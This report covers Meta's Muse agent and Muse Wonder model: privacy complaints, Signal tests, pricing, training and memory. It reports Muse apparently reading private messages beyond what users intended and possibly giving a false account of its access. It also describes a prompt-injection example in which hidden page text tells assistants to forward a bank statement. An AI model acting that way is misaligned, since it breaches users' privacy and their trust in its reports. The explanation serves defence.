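The best-known complaint came from Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* described it on 23 September. Aten had been talking about the new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles. Moments later, Muse notified Aten that the conversation would make a good column and offered to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten said he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered explicitly choosing not to.

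When Aten questioned Muse, it responded that it had read his notifications. TechRadar called this explanation a lie, but a model has no reliable way to find out how text got into its context window, and it can produce a false account as fluently as a true one. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) went further than Aten's story, reporting that Muse was uploading past and present messages to Meta's cloud even when users had told it not to.

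Meta disputed this. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said the company did not believe Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026). If Meta is right, Aten must have allowed access and either forgotten doing so or not understood what he was allowing.

Manton Reece, who develops the blogging app Micro.blog, tested whether Meta's position was technically plausible. He added code to his own app to read the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations on the Mac. macOS blocked it because the user must first grant a permission called Full Disk Access. He then tried to read the database through Terminal, another program that might already have this permission. macOS showed a confirmation request, which Reece thought Aten would have noticed. He was "pretty confident" that Muse doesn't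 read the database without permission.

Reece's test is good evidence about the database, but a program that can see the screen can read an open conversation without accessing the database. Two months later, a Reuters investigation found Muse reading messages this way.

### The Signal tests

Meta's employees also complained. For the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behavior by Muse. One employee received a reminder on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She called it "an extreme privacy violation" and wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

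Reuters then tried to reproduce the behavior with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from push notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with the accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities use a computer and let an app read and control the screen. Neither method used Connector, the tool that links Muse to the apps a user has chosen. iPhones blocked the same requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026).

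Muse didn't break Signal's encryption. End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, but the receiving device has to decrypt it so its owner can read it. Any program that can read the notification or the screen can read the message too.

The tests showed that Muse could access the messages when told to. The evidence that it also did so unprompted comes from the accounts of people like Aten and the Meta employee.

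Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Meta told Fortune that Android users must opt in to notification access, which any app can request, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice on a settings screen (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation'*).

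Meta and its critics could both be telling the truth. Someone setting up Muse on a Mac might refuse to connect Messages but allow accessibility and screen recording so that Muse can operate the computer. Those permissions would still give Muse access to the messages. If Aten did this, he refused access, as he says, but also gave permission, as Meta says. This is conjecture, but it fits both accounts and the Reuters tests.

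Some evidence that could settle the matter probably exists. macOS records which permissions each app has and when they last changed, so Aten's computer may show what Muse was allowed to do in September, unless he has changed the settings since. Muse's activity record or Meta's logs should show which tool returned the text of the messages.

A tester could also check Meta's account by installing the September version of Muse on a new Mac, refusing every permission and receiving a message that contains an invented phrase. If Muse later repeated the phrase, Meta's account would be wrong. If Muse repeated it only after the tester allowed accessibility and screen recording, the problem would be that the setup screens don't make clear what those permissions expose. A similar test on a new Android phone would show whether notification access is on by default.

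The Mac test now also needs an old version of macOS, because Apple changed the operating system in the week of the Reuters report to give people more control over how agents use their data. Bot Mutiny reports that the update restricted the accessibility route and added permissions specifically for agents.

On 20 November Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, also announced measures to stop agents from reading the app's screen on iPhones and, where Signal can detect them, on Android phones. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) directs these measures at the assistants that Apple and Google build into their operating systems, so the underlying problem extends well beyond Meta.

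### Bank balances, real or invented

Other employees feared that Muse was showing them strangers' data. One employee used Muse for weather and tide information for fishing. Earlier in November, Muse added to its usual message that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance $5,899.57. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with Muse and was "afraid it's sending other's bank info to me". Colleagues received messages about a childcare request they had not made and orders they had not placed. After a conversation about picking up a coffee table, one of them raised the possibility of a "cross-account context leak". Such a leak would break the main promise of the virtual machine, that each person's data stays separate.

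A member of the MSL team said instead that the model appeared to be hallucinating in response to Muse's built-in prompts, which are meant to engage people between sessions. This is plausible, since a model asked for an update when there is nothing to report may well invent one. He added that the hallucinations tended toward "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security, and that other people had received made-up Bitcoin balances.

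Ma wrote that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Paul reported that Reuters could not establish whether Muse had made up the information or taken it from other users. Reuters' version is safer to rely on because the hallucination explanation came from Meta's own staff.

Meta could check whether the balances were leaked by searching for a user who had both on that day. If it found none, hallucination would be the likely explanation. A match would almost certainly mean a leak rather than a coincidence. There are a million possible balances below $10,000, counted to the cent, and so a trillion possible pairs. Assuming every balance in that range is equally likely, an invented pair would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching a real user's, even if ten million users had accounts at both banks.

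Meta also said that its employees use different versions of Muse, with some functions that the public versions lack. The public may therefore never have seen some of these faults. But the Reuters tests indicated that the Signal problem was continuing and could affect other people.

Mark Zuckerberg has cited Muse's protections when dismissing calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have good reasons to build safe products, because they want to earn people's trust and avoid legal risk. But Reuters reports that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. These terms weaken his argument, because a company faces less legal risk when it shifts responsibility to its customers.

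### Prompt injection

Even if Muse respected every permission, it could still follow an attacker's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. In the dinner-party example, a recipe site might contain white text on a white background, invisible to the user, telling AI assistants to forward the user's latest bank statement to a certain address. Once Muse reads the page, that text is in the context window beside the user's request, and no model can reliably tell the instructions it should follow from the ones it should ignore. Muse may then make a tool call that sends the statement.

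Meta has published a guideline for developers on this danger, the Agents Rule of Two. It lists three properties of an agent:

- it processes input that could come from an attacker;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The idea builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent that reads hostile web pages but has no private data can't leak any, and one that reads private mail but can't send anything can't pass it on.

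Muse needs all three for nearly every task Meta advertises. For the dinner alone, it has to read web pages, search private mail and send invitations. Meta's rule therefore requires supervision, which Sentinel and the approval requests provide.

An attacker can't extract a password the model has never seen, and a single-use card is worth little once Muse has used it. But Muse has to read the contents of a mailbox to be useful, so it can't keep them from the model as it does passwords. Protecting them depends on Sentinel recognizing suspicious requests and on the user reading approval messages properly before tapping yes. Attackers can also get an agent to leak data through actions that look harmless, such as opening a web address that contains the stolen text.

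Notification access makes the problem worse. An attacker who has a user's phone number can send a text, and an agent that reads notifications will read it even if the user never opens it. This is an inference from the permissions, not a reported attack on Muse.

Meta pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for a report of such weaknesses, according to eesel. Reuters, working with Signal and AI Now, showed that Muse uses permissions in ways people don't expect, which is a different security issue from whether a stranger can take control of it.

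### The Montana investigation

On 23 November Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a group of states in an investigation of Muse. He cited reports that Muse builds profiles of its users and may have shown people's personal details, including bank balances, to others. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) noted that his office did not name the other states.

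Knudsen sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which attorneys general use to obtain documents before deciding whether to sue. The demand covers every document on how Meta uses data from Muse's users, and any profile or page that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life", which is close to Walsh's allegation in October. It also includes questions about minors and whether Meta's age checks work, since the app is only for adults. Knudsen is investigating whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the product safe and secure.

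In October, US senators asked Meta about "serious" privacy risks, but their inquiry concerned its AI glasses rather than Muse (Dent, 2026, *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*). The two subjects may soon overlap, because Meta plans to put Muse on the glasses.

The Montana demand could produce evidence missing from the public dispute. Meta's internal documents might show whether the bank balances belonged to real customers, and what the company expected people to understand when they set up the app. Meta has 30 days to respond, until late December.

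## The release of 12 October 2026: two models, their prices and their users

On 12 October Meta put Muse Wonder on sale to developers, through its Model API and in Muse Code, and promised it "soon" to people who already used the Muse app. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, called the release narrow compared with the claims and spending behind it. The model was known internally as Watermelon, and its release met the October target that The Information had reported in August.

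### Specifications

Wonder accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF documents, and returns text. Its context window is 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens, which Meta rounds to 1 million. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex.ai, 2026) lists a maximum response of 943,718 tokens, nine tenths of the window. A response of that length would cost nearly $19. If the prompt and the response share the window, as they do for Muse Spark 1.2, it would leave room for a prompt of about 105,000 tokens. Hardly anyone needs an answer that long, but reasoning tokens also count as output, and a low limit could cut the model off in the middle of a hard problem.

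The *Models* page of Meta's developer documentation lists the same context window for Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2, and the same inputs apart from audio. Wonder therefore has no more room for documents and tool results than the model Meta released in July, so any improvement on long tasks would come from how it uses the window.

Wonder Full takes the same inputs and has the same context window as Wonder. Meta presents Wonder Full as more capable and Wonder as faster. The model catalog LLM Reference, in *Muse Models by AI at Meta*, lists no parameter count for either, though it lists one for Meta's open models. For customers, the most obvious difference between the two is how they get access.

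### Access and prices

Le Recul's *Muse Wonder : Meta affirme avoir rattrapé OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), by a French site that tests AI products, sets out what Meta charged at launch:

| Access | Price | Models | Usage allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Model API | Per million tokens: $4 input, $0.20 cached input, $20 output | Wonder | Pay per use |
| Muse Code Everyday | $5 a month | Wonder, Muse Spark, Muse Image | The base amount |
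| Muse Code High | $15 a month | The same | 5 times the base |
| Muse Code Power | $50 a month | The same, plus **Wonder Full** | 20 times the base |
| Muse Code Maximum | $200 a month | The same, plus **Wonder Full** | 80 times the base |
| Muse app, free | $0 | No date for Wonder | No figure |
| Muse app, paid | $20 or $100 a month | Wonder "soon" | No figure |

Meta said in its press release that Wonder Full was available to "Muse Code subscribers", but subscribers on the $5 and $15 plans don't get it. Access starts at $50 a month. That plan gives twice as much usage per dollar as the cheapest plan. The $200 plan costs four times as much as the $50 plan and gives four times the usage.

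The Rundown University warns that the Muse app and Muse Code have separate subscriptions, so a person who pays $100 a month for the app shouldn't expect that subscription to include the coding tool. It also says the plans with Wonder Full may not be available everywhere.

Muse Code subscriptions start in what Meta calls Contributor mode, which lets the company train its models on what subscribers submit, including their code, unless they change the setting. On the API, Meta gives Spark 1.3 customers a very large discount for the same permission. The low price of the Muse Code plans may include a similar discount, but a programmer who signs up to try Wonder Full can easily give the permission without noticing. That could be a breach of contract for someone working on an employer's private code.

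### What a task might cost

An agent resends its whole prompt to the model at every step, including all the earlier tool results. The provider can store and reuse its calculations for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed, and charge less for those tokens, which are called cached input. On Wonder, cached input costs a twentieth of the normal input price.

A task might, for example, use 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens. An agent would reach these input totals by calling the model 19 times and adding about 10,500 tokens to the prompt each time.

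| | Tokens | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $0.80 | $0.25 |
| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $0.36 | $0.27 |
| Output | 100,000 | $2.00 | $0.43 |
| **Total** | | **$3.16** | **$0.95** |

Without caching, the same task would cost $10.00 on Wonder and about $2.93 on Spark 1.3. Web searches cost an extra $0.003 each, so 50 would add 15 cents to the Wonder bill.

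Wonder costs 3.3 times as much here, but the ratio falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the agent makes n calls and adds the same number of tokens, a, each time. The total input is then a·n(n+1)/2, of which only a·n is new, so the new share is 2/(n+1). That is 10% for 19 calls and 2% for 99. A task of 99 calls, with the same additions and output per call, would just fit in the context window and would cost about $24.80 on Wonder and $11.18 on Spark 1.3. The ratio falls to 2.2 because most of the tokens are cached, and Wonder's cached price is close to Spark's ($0.20 against $0.15). Both totals assume that the cache lasts for the whole task, which it may not.

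Whether Wonder is worth the extra money depends on what a failure costs. If a failed attempt costs only tokens and the agent tries again, Wonder is cheaper in the 19-call example only if it succeeds more than 3.3 times as often as Spark 1.3, which is impossible when Spark succeeds more than about 30% of the time. But somebody usually has to find and deal with the failure. The two bills differ by about $2.20, roughly two minutes' pay for someone who earns $60 an hour, so Wonder is cheaper overall if it saves that person more than about two minutes of checking and correcting.

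These sums also hold only if both models use the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. The cost per task that Artificial Analysis measured is a better guide to real bills.

Meta had competed on price, but Wonder's output tokens cost 4.7 times as much as Spark 1.3's. Meta still sells Spark 1.3, so developers can use it for routine steps and reserve Wonder for difficult ones.

### Wonder Full without an API

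An API lets a company's own software send requests to a model. An insurer could use it to build Wonder into an app that helps customers with claims. It couldn't do this with Wonder Full, because Meta doesn't sell access to that model by the token. A $50 subscription wouldn't make it possible either. According to The Rundown University, the subscription works through its own credential for Muse Code, and Meta bills any other API key at the usual rates.

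Developers need the figures for Wonder, since most of the highest scores Meta reported belong to Wonder Full, which they can't build on. Meta caused a similar problem with Llama 4 when it advertised the score of a special version of Maverick, but this case is much less serious. Meta gave Wonder Full its own name and reported its scores separately, and anyone who can buy the $50 plan can use it.

Outside testers without early access have to use the models through Muse Code. They can run tests on a larger scale with its "headless" mode, which works without anyone at the keyboard and which The Rundown University used to try the standard Wonder. But their scores would reflect Muse Code as well as the model. Comparing Wonder with Wonder Full would be easier, since Muse Code offers both. Artificial Analysis probably had early access from Meta, because it had scored both models by 16 October and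 Riley reported a result from its index on launch day.

Contributor mode is also a problem for testers. It is the default for new subscriptions, so if a tester runs a benchmark's secret questions without changing the setting, Meta may use them for training. Later Muse models could then score well because they had trained on the questions, even if Meta didn't intend this. After the accusations about Llama 4, Meta and testers both have good reason to avoid it.

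### The rollout by early December

On 10 November LLM Reference still listed Wonder at $4 and $20. OpenRouter and Vercel, which pass developers' requests on to Meta, charged the same. LLM Reference's *Meta Model API* listed prices for seven models on Meta's own service, including the new and much cheaper Muse Ember but not Wonder Full. Prices and access therefore did not change in the first four weeks, and there is no sign that they had changed by early December.

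It is not clear whether Wonder had reached anyone in the Muse app by then. Meta had said that subscribers would get it first, but not when. People's experiences with the app in October or November may therefore not be evidence about Wonder. That includes the invented or leaked bank balances that Meta's employees reported, which may have come from Wonder, Spark 1.3 or a model that only employees had.

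People on the free tier may never get Wonder itself. Meta said in its launch post that it would use Wonder "to develop specialized models that we can bring to everyone using Muse", which seems to mean smaller models trained with Wonder's help. It also mentioned using Wonder for "processes that require more intelligence", so the app may use it for some requests and a cheaper model for the rest. When the app came out, Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of the heaviest users. If he is right, most of Muse's users will use other models. That is a sensible way to run an expensive service, but it fits poorly with Meta's description of Wonder as a major step toward "personal superintelligence for everyone".

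### Will Meta release Wonder's weights?

On launch day, Meta had not said whether it would open-source Muse Wonder. The open-source pledge it made in August was about Muse Spark 1.2. Three days after the launch, when Meta released Muse Spark Open, Wang cited both safety and capabilities in saying that the company would "generally not open-source our most powerful models" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). He added that Meta intended to keep releasing good open models, and that most of the world's AI would run on open models, which he thought should be American.

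Safety is a familiar reason, but "capabilities" is vaguer, and Wang may have meant that more capable models are more dangerous. Meta also has a commercial reason to withhold Wonder's weights. By November, the hosting companies Together AI and Fireworks AI were selling Muse Spark Open at the price Meta charges for Spark 1.3. If they had Wonder's weights, they could compete for its customers too, and Meta would find it hard to keep charging $20 for output.

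Wang's wording doesn't rule out Meta opening Wonder later. He spoke of the company's most powerful models, and Wonder will stop being one when Meta releases something better. Meta opened what is very probably Spark 1.2, for example, when that model was ten weeks old. Constantin writes that Wonder "stays closed", which is true for now.

Constantin also sees a conflict with Zuckerberg's remark on the Sources podcast five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. But a company can release a model without giving away its weights, and Meta did release Wonder. Zuckerberg's remark would apply more directly to a model that Meta kept for its own staff.

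Developers can instead download Muse Spark Open, under a license that Lambert (2026) describes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Companies that put the model in a product must display "Built with Muse", and those with total revenue of more than $20 million a month need a separate license from Meta. Everyone must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, which makes it legally uncertain whether a developer can use its text to train another model. The license allows internal research and applications. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but still thinks a complicated license is an unnecessary risk for a company that wants to win developers back.

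The license may also matter in Europe. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act excuses developers of free and open models from some of the documentation they would otherwise owe to regulators. It is doubtful that either model qualifies, although Constantin argues that the exemption rewards Meta's split between open and closed models. The exemption requires a free and open license, and one with a revenue limit and a list of permitted uses may not count. It also doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. If Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, it very likely belongs in that category, in which case publishing its weights would not have spared Meta the documentation.

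## How the models were trained and whether their skills carry over to new tasks

Meta has published little about how it trained Muse Wonder, though it has said more about the data center it used. It claims that Wonder Full handles unfamiliar tasks better than its benchmark scores suggest, because the new models were built from larger base models. Its only evidence is a plot comparing Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3.

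### The scaling ladder

A developer can do only a few very large training runs, and a mistake in one can waste months. It therefore first tests choices such as the network design, the mix of training data and the training settings on smaller models. Meta calls its version of this approach a scaling ladder. In April, Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on the ladder and said larger models were in development. It calls the Wonder models the next step.

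At each step, the team uses a scaling law from its small models to predict the error of a much larger one. With α = 0.05 again, a hundred times the compute should reduce the error to about 79% of its earlier value (100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79). If the large model reaches that level, the recipe works at the new size and the team can use it for the next step. If the error falls only to 85%, something has gone wrong. For example, the settings may suit only small networks, or the team may have run short of good data. The team can look for the fault before paying for an even larger run.

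A scaling law of this kind predicts how well a model guesses the next token, not how well it completes a task such as getting an insurance claim paid. Reinforcement learning needs its own checks, and Meta acknowledged in April that it is "notoriously prone to instability" at large scale.

Meta says Wonder builds on the April work in both stages of training. The launch post's section on scaling doesn't compare Wonder's results with a forecast, so outsiders can't tell how well the ladder worked. It also omits the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute. *Life After Llama* likewise listed the first Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

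Muse Spark Open is the best clue to Wonder's size. It is a mixture-of-experts model that routes each token to 8 of 256 sub-networks, or experts, according to NVIDIA (2026), so it uses only a small part of its 816 billion parameters at a time. If Spark 1.3 has the same base model, which Meta hasn't said, a "larger" base for Wonder probably means more than 816 billion parameters. Meta could also mean that Wonder uses more parameters for each token. Either would help explain the higher price, though Meta may have raised it for other reasons.

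### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Meta trained both Wonder models on what it calls "diverse, long-running tasks". These are difficult to learn from because the model may work for hours before it gets a score. If a model completes a task only once in 200 attempts, about 8% of batches of sixteen attempts will contain a success, and the rest will have no successful attempt to reinforce. If it starts out succeeding once in ten attempts, over 80% of batches will contain at least one success. Training on long tasks therefore depends heavily on having a good base model.

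Meta doesn't describe Wonder's tasks or graders in any detail. It said more about Spark 1.2 in the August announcement that Willison quoted. Meta trained that model on writing whole code repositories, completing large projects and doing automated research. It also used rejection sampling, which means having a model attempt a task many times, discarding the poor attempts and training on the rest. It adjusted the training for work with subagents and for compaction, in which an agent replaces older material in its context window with a summary so it can keep working. Wonder's training probably included something similar, since its context window is no larger than Spark's and its tasks are at least as long.

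### Prometheus

Meta trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a cluster of data centers in New Albany, Ohio. Two years ago, the site handled ordinary web traffic. The cluster now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster from the engineers' perspective.

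Meta's description of Prometheus as "gigawatt-scale" refers to its planned size. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a page of estimates that the research group updated on 2 October, the computing equipment could draw 368 megawatts from January and 471 megawatts by the end of August. Cooling adds to these figures but is unlikely to double them. Epoch AI doesn't expect Prometheus to pass a gigawatt until the third quarter of 2028. In July 2025 Zuckerberg cited a report that Meta was on track to be the first lab with a supercluster of more than a gigawatt, as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta unveils new plans for multi-gigawatt datacenter clusters the size of Manhattan*. Prometheus came online in 2026 as planned, at roughly half a gigawatt.

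Epoch AI's estimates rest on satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment. Some of the GPUs are in weatherproof tents, and an infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from the roofs of four of six tents beside a gas power plant. The plant's turbines appeared to be running at about 69% of capacity, which is consistent with the video. The group estimates that the cluster has the computing power of 536,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Newer chips each do the work of more than two H100s, so the cluster probably has between 200,000 and 250,000 GPUs.

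Meta groups the GPUs in sets of 72, each working as a single accelerator. In the version with NVIDIA's GB200 chips, each set fills two racks, and every GPU can exchange 800 gigabits per second with the rest of the cluster. NVIDIA says Meta trained Muse Spark Open on the newer GB300.

In a large training run, the GPUs divide up the data and the model, and they have to exchange an enormous amount of data to combine their results before the next step can begin. In February, Meta (2026) described the part of its network that joins buildings and regions. The links between two regions carry 16 to 48 petabits per second, enough for 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs to send data at full speed. But the networks inside the buildings can typically send about 4.5 times as much data to this part of the network as it can accept, so engineers have to place the GPUs that communicate the most near one another. Long cables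 also hold a lot of data in transit, so Meta uses switches with enough memory to store it when the next link is busy.

One slow GPU can hold up thousands of others because they wait for one another. Meta already had this problem when training Llama 3, the hardware site TweakTown reported. Midday heat changed the training speed by 1% to 2%, and when tens of thousands of GPUs changed their power use at once, demand swung by up to tens of megawatts.

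Engineers call the share of a cluster's time that goes into useful training its goodput. The rest goes on stoppages, restarts and repeated work. Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85% for Wonder's pretraining and above 90% for its reinforcement learning. Interruptions came once every 47,000 GPU-hours on average, and firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the figure to more than 54,000. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour, so a larger job stops more often:

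| GPUs in the job | Time between interruptions during Wonder's training | After the later fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 50,000 | 56 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 32 minutes |

Meta doesn't say how many GPUs it used for Wonder. If it used 100,000, goodput of 85% would leave about four minutes per interruption to find the fault, reload a saved copy of the model and redo the lost work. Recovering that quickly would be impressive. Without the number of GPUs or the length of the run, nobody can work out the total compute from these figures.

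Fixing firmware on a cluster of this size is also slow. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, Vashishtha (2026) recalls an update that stopped automatically after six days because too many machines appeared to have restarted badly, but those machines had been stuck before the update reached them. The engineer changed the check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy, and the rollout finished nine days later.

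### Benchmaxxing and the generalization plot

"Benchmaxxing" is slang for tuning a model to popular benchmarks, so that its scores rise more than its general ability. A team can do this by writing thousands of practice tasks that resemble a benchmark, and the model may get much better at them and hardly better at anything else. Critics accused Meta of going further with Llama 4 by training on the test questions themselves. The opposite is "big model smell", a compliment for a model that handles a wider range of work than its scores suggest. Meta mentions both terms in the launch post and tries to measure the difference.

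Each point on Meta's plot shows one model at one level of reasoning effort. The horizontal axis is a combined score on tasks like those Meta focused on in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The vertical axis is the average score on tasks Meta did not target. With more reasoning, both models score higher on both axes. Wonder Full scores higher on the untargeted tasks than the trend in Spark 1.3's points would predict.

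The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read such a plot:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Targeted tasks | Untargeted tasks | Untargeted score on Spark's trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark 1.3 | Low | 50 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Spark 1.3 | Medium | 60 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Spark 1.3 | High | 70 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Wonder Full | Low | 60 | 51 | 46 | +5 |
| Wonder Full | Medium | 70 | 57 | 52 | +5 |
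| Wonder Full | High | 80 | 63 | 58 | +5 |

Here Spark 1.3 gains 6 points on untargeted tasks for every 10 on targeted ones. At high effort, Wonder Full scores 11 points higher than Spark 1.3 on untargeted tasks and 10 points higher on targeted ones. Spark's trend accounts for 6 of the 11 points, and the other 5 are the upward shift. A benchmaxxed model might score 80 on targeted tasks and only 52 on the others, which would put it 6 points below the trend. The last row is less reliable than the two above it because Spark 1.3 never reached 80 on targeted tasks, so the trend there is extrapolated.

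### Is the larger base model the cause?

Meta attributes the shift to the larger, stronger base models behind Wonder and Wonder Full, which it says help post-training gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

There is a good case for this, since pretraining covers far more subjects than any collection of reinforcement learning tasks. A weak base model may learn to pass the training tasks through narrow tricks, such as repeating the commands that usually work in one program, while a strong one may already be able to work out the likely cause of an error from its message. Reinforcement learning then only has to make the strong model do this more often, which also helps in programs that weren't used in training. Extra training on only the targeted tasks would have moved Wonder Full to the right on the plot but not above the trend.

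In Meta's April results, Muse Spark also improved on tasks that the team had kept out of training. But those tasks may have been of the same kind as the training tasks, which would make them an easier test than the one in October.

However, the choice of baseline could exaggerate the shift. Spark 1.3's trend shows how more reasoning affects a single model, while Wonder Full is a different model with different training. Suppose a new model scored 10 points higher than Spark 1.3 on every task, at every effort setting. With the invented numbers, it would lie 4 points above the trend, because a gain of 10 points on targeted tasks goes with a gain of only 6 on untargeted ones along the trend. Equal progress on both kinds of task could then explain 4 of Wonder Full's 5 points. The size of this effect depends on the slope of the real trend, and it would be zero if the slope were 1. Spark 1.1, 1.2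 and 1.3 at the same effort setting would be a better baseline, since they would show how well earlier improvements in training carried over.

Meta also chose both sets of tasks. A task that it didn't target can still resemble one that it did, and Wonder's training on varied long tasks may have made some of the "unfamiliar" ones more familiar. If the vertical axis averaged ten tests and two of them rose by 25 points for this reason, the average would rise by 5 points, which is the whole shift in the table, even if the other eight didn't improve.

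The plot shows only two models, which also makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Meta changed the mix of tasks, the amount of coding practice and the harness training between Spark 1.1 and 1.2, and it may have changed as much between Spark 1.3 and Wonder. Better pretraining data could also make a base model stronger at the same size. Meta's phrase "larger, stronger" allows for that, but a developer deciding whether to pay for more parameters or better data would need to know which one helped.

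In the most informative experiment, Meta would apply each post-training recipe, Spark 1.3's and Wonder's, to both the old base model and the new one. If both models with the new base lay above the trend, Meta's explanation would look right. If the shift depended on the post-training recipe instead, the explanation would be wrong. To separate the effect of size from that of data, Meta would also need base models of different sizes trained on the same data. It may already have some, because a scaling ladder tests one training recipe at several sizes.

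Meta could provide other useful evidence at much lower cost by naming the tasks, publishing the separate scores and adding the standard Wonder model to the plot. Meta says Wonder also has a larger base than Spark 1.3, so it should show an upward shift too.

Outside researchers can write new tasks and give them to Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full, though they can't run the experiment without the base models. If Wonder Full still did better than Spark's trend predicted, the shift would be real, whatever its cause. Whether the shift is real matters more to most customers than what caused it, since their own tasks are unlikely to be on Meta's list.

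## Active Memory and Active Focus

A personal agent gets tasks that no training set covered, and Meta singles out two abilities for dealing with them. In the launch post, Meta's definition of Active Memory includes carrying a user's context between conversations and "actively retrieving the details relevant to the task at hand". Its definition of Active Focus includes persisting through obstacles, trying other approaches, adapting to new information, asking for clarification when needed and checking in before important actions.

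The two names describe behavior, and Meta has not described a new part of the network that produces either one. Its next announcement suggests that no such part exists. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, Meta rolled out specialized versions of its existing models, trained with Wonder, to everyone who uses Muse or the Meta AI chatbot on 6 November. Meta said these versions had both abilities. If an older model can gain Active Memory through more training, the ability can't depend on a component that only Wonder has.

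### What the model does and what the product does

Wonder retains nothing after a conversation ends, so other software has to save memories, keep each user's separate, search them, and delete them on request. Muse stores them on each user's virtual machine, but a company that builds its own product on Wonder has to arrange its own storage.

The model judges what is worth writing down, when to look something up and how to use the result. Developers commonly divide the work between the product and the model in one of two ways. In the first, the product searches the store before the model runs and adds to the prompt whatever resembles the user's request. This is simple, but "book a table for Friday" doesn't resemble "Dana is allergic to shellfish", so the search may miss the allergy. In the second, the model has a search tool and can look for the guests' allergies even if nobody mentions them.

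Meta's word "actively" fits the second design, but in its account of Active Memory, Meta doesn't say which design Muse uses, what form the memories take, how long the product keeps them, or whether Wonder's training rewarded it for using them well.

Wonder's long context window cannot replace a memory store. Someone who exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with an agent would fill the window in about seven months, and cost would become a problem long before then. A full window costs about $4.20 per call at Meta's list price, or 21 cents if all of it is cached, and an agent may make dozens of calls for one task. The product therefore has to select a small part of the past exchanges to include in each call.

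### How memory fails

Remembering something useful takes three steps: deciding what to keep, recognizing later that it matters, and retrieving it.

The first decision, what to keep, comes before anyone knows what future tasks will need. If the agent keeps too little, it loses passing remarks that later turn out to matter. If it keeps a lot, more of what it stores goes out of date. A user who was vegetarian in March may be eating meat by October without mentioning the change. Dates help because the model can prefer the newer of two conflicting facts, but only if the product stored both. Summaries also make deletion harder, because deleting the original message doesn't remove a fact that the product has already included in a summary of the user's habits.

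Recognition is difficult because most of what an agent has stored is irrelevant to any one task. Suppose the store holds 1,000 facts and five of them are relevant to tonight's dinner. A filter that catches 90% of the relevant facts and lets through 2% of the others will return four or five useful facts and about 20 useless ones. The useless ones use tokens and can distort the answer. For example, if a user once researched divorce law for a friend, the agent might offer unwanted advice about separation when the user books a cottage for two. A stricter filter would remove most of the useless facts but would also lose some of the relevant ones.

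An agent can reveal a correct and relevant fact to the wrong person. For example, when drafting a note to an employer about a missed meeting, it might explain that the user had an appointment at a fertility clinic, which the user had told the agent but not the employer. To avoid this, the agent has to consider who will read the text as well as what the text is about. Muse faces this problem more often than an ordinary chatbot because it writes to other people on its user's behalf.

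In at least one system, recognition was by far the weakest step. *Recall Is Not Memory* (Churchill, 2026) summarizes MemUse, a study of a chat agent that 40 people used over four months in 1,872 sessions. When asked directly for stored facts, the system recalled 78.8% of them. With the same model and context, it brought up only 7.9% in conversations where the same facts would have helped.

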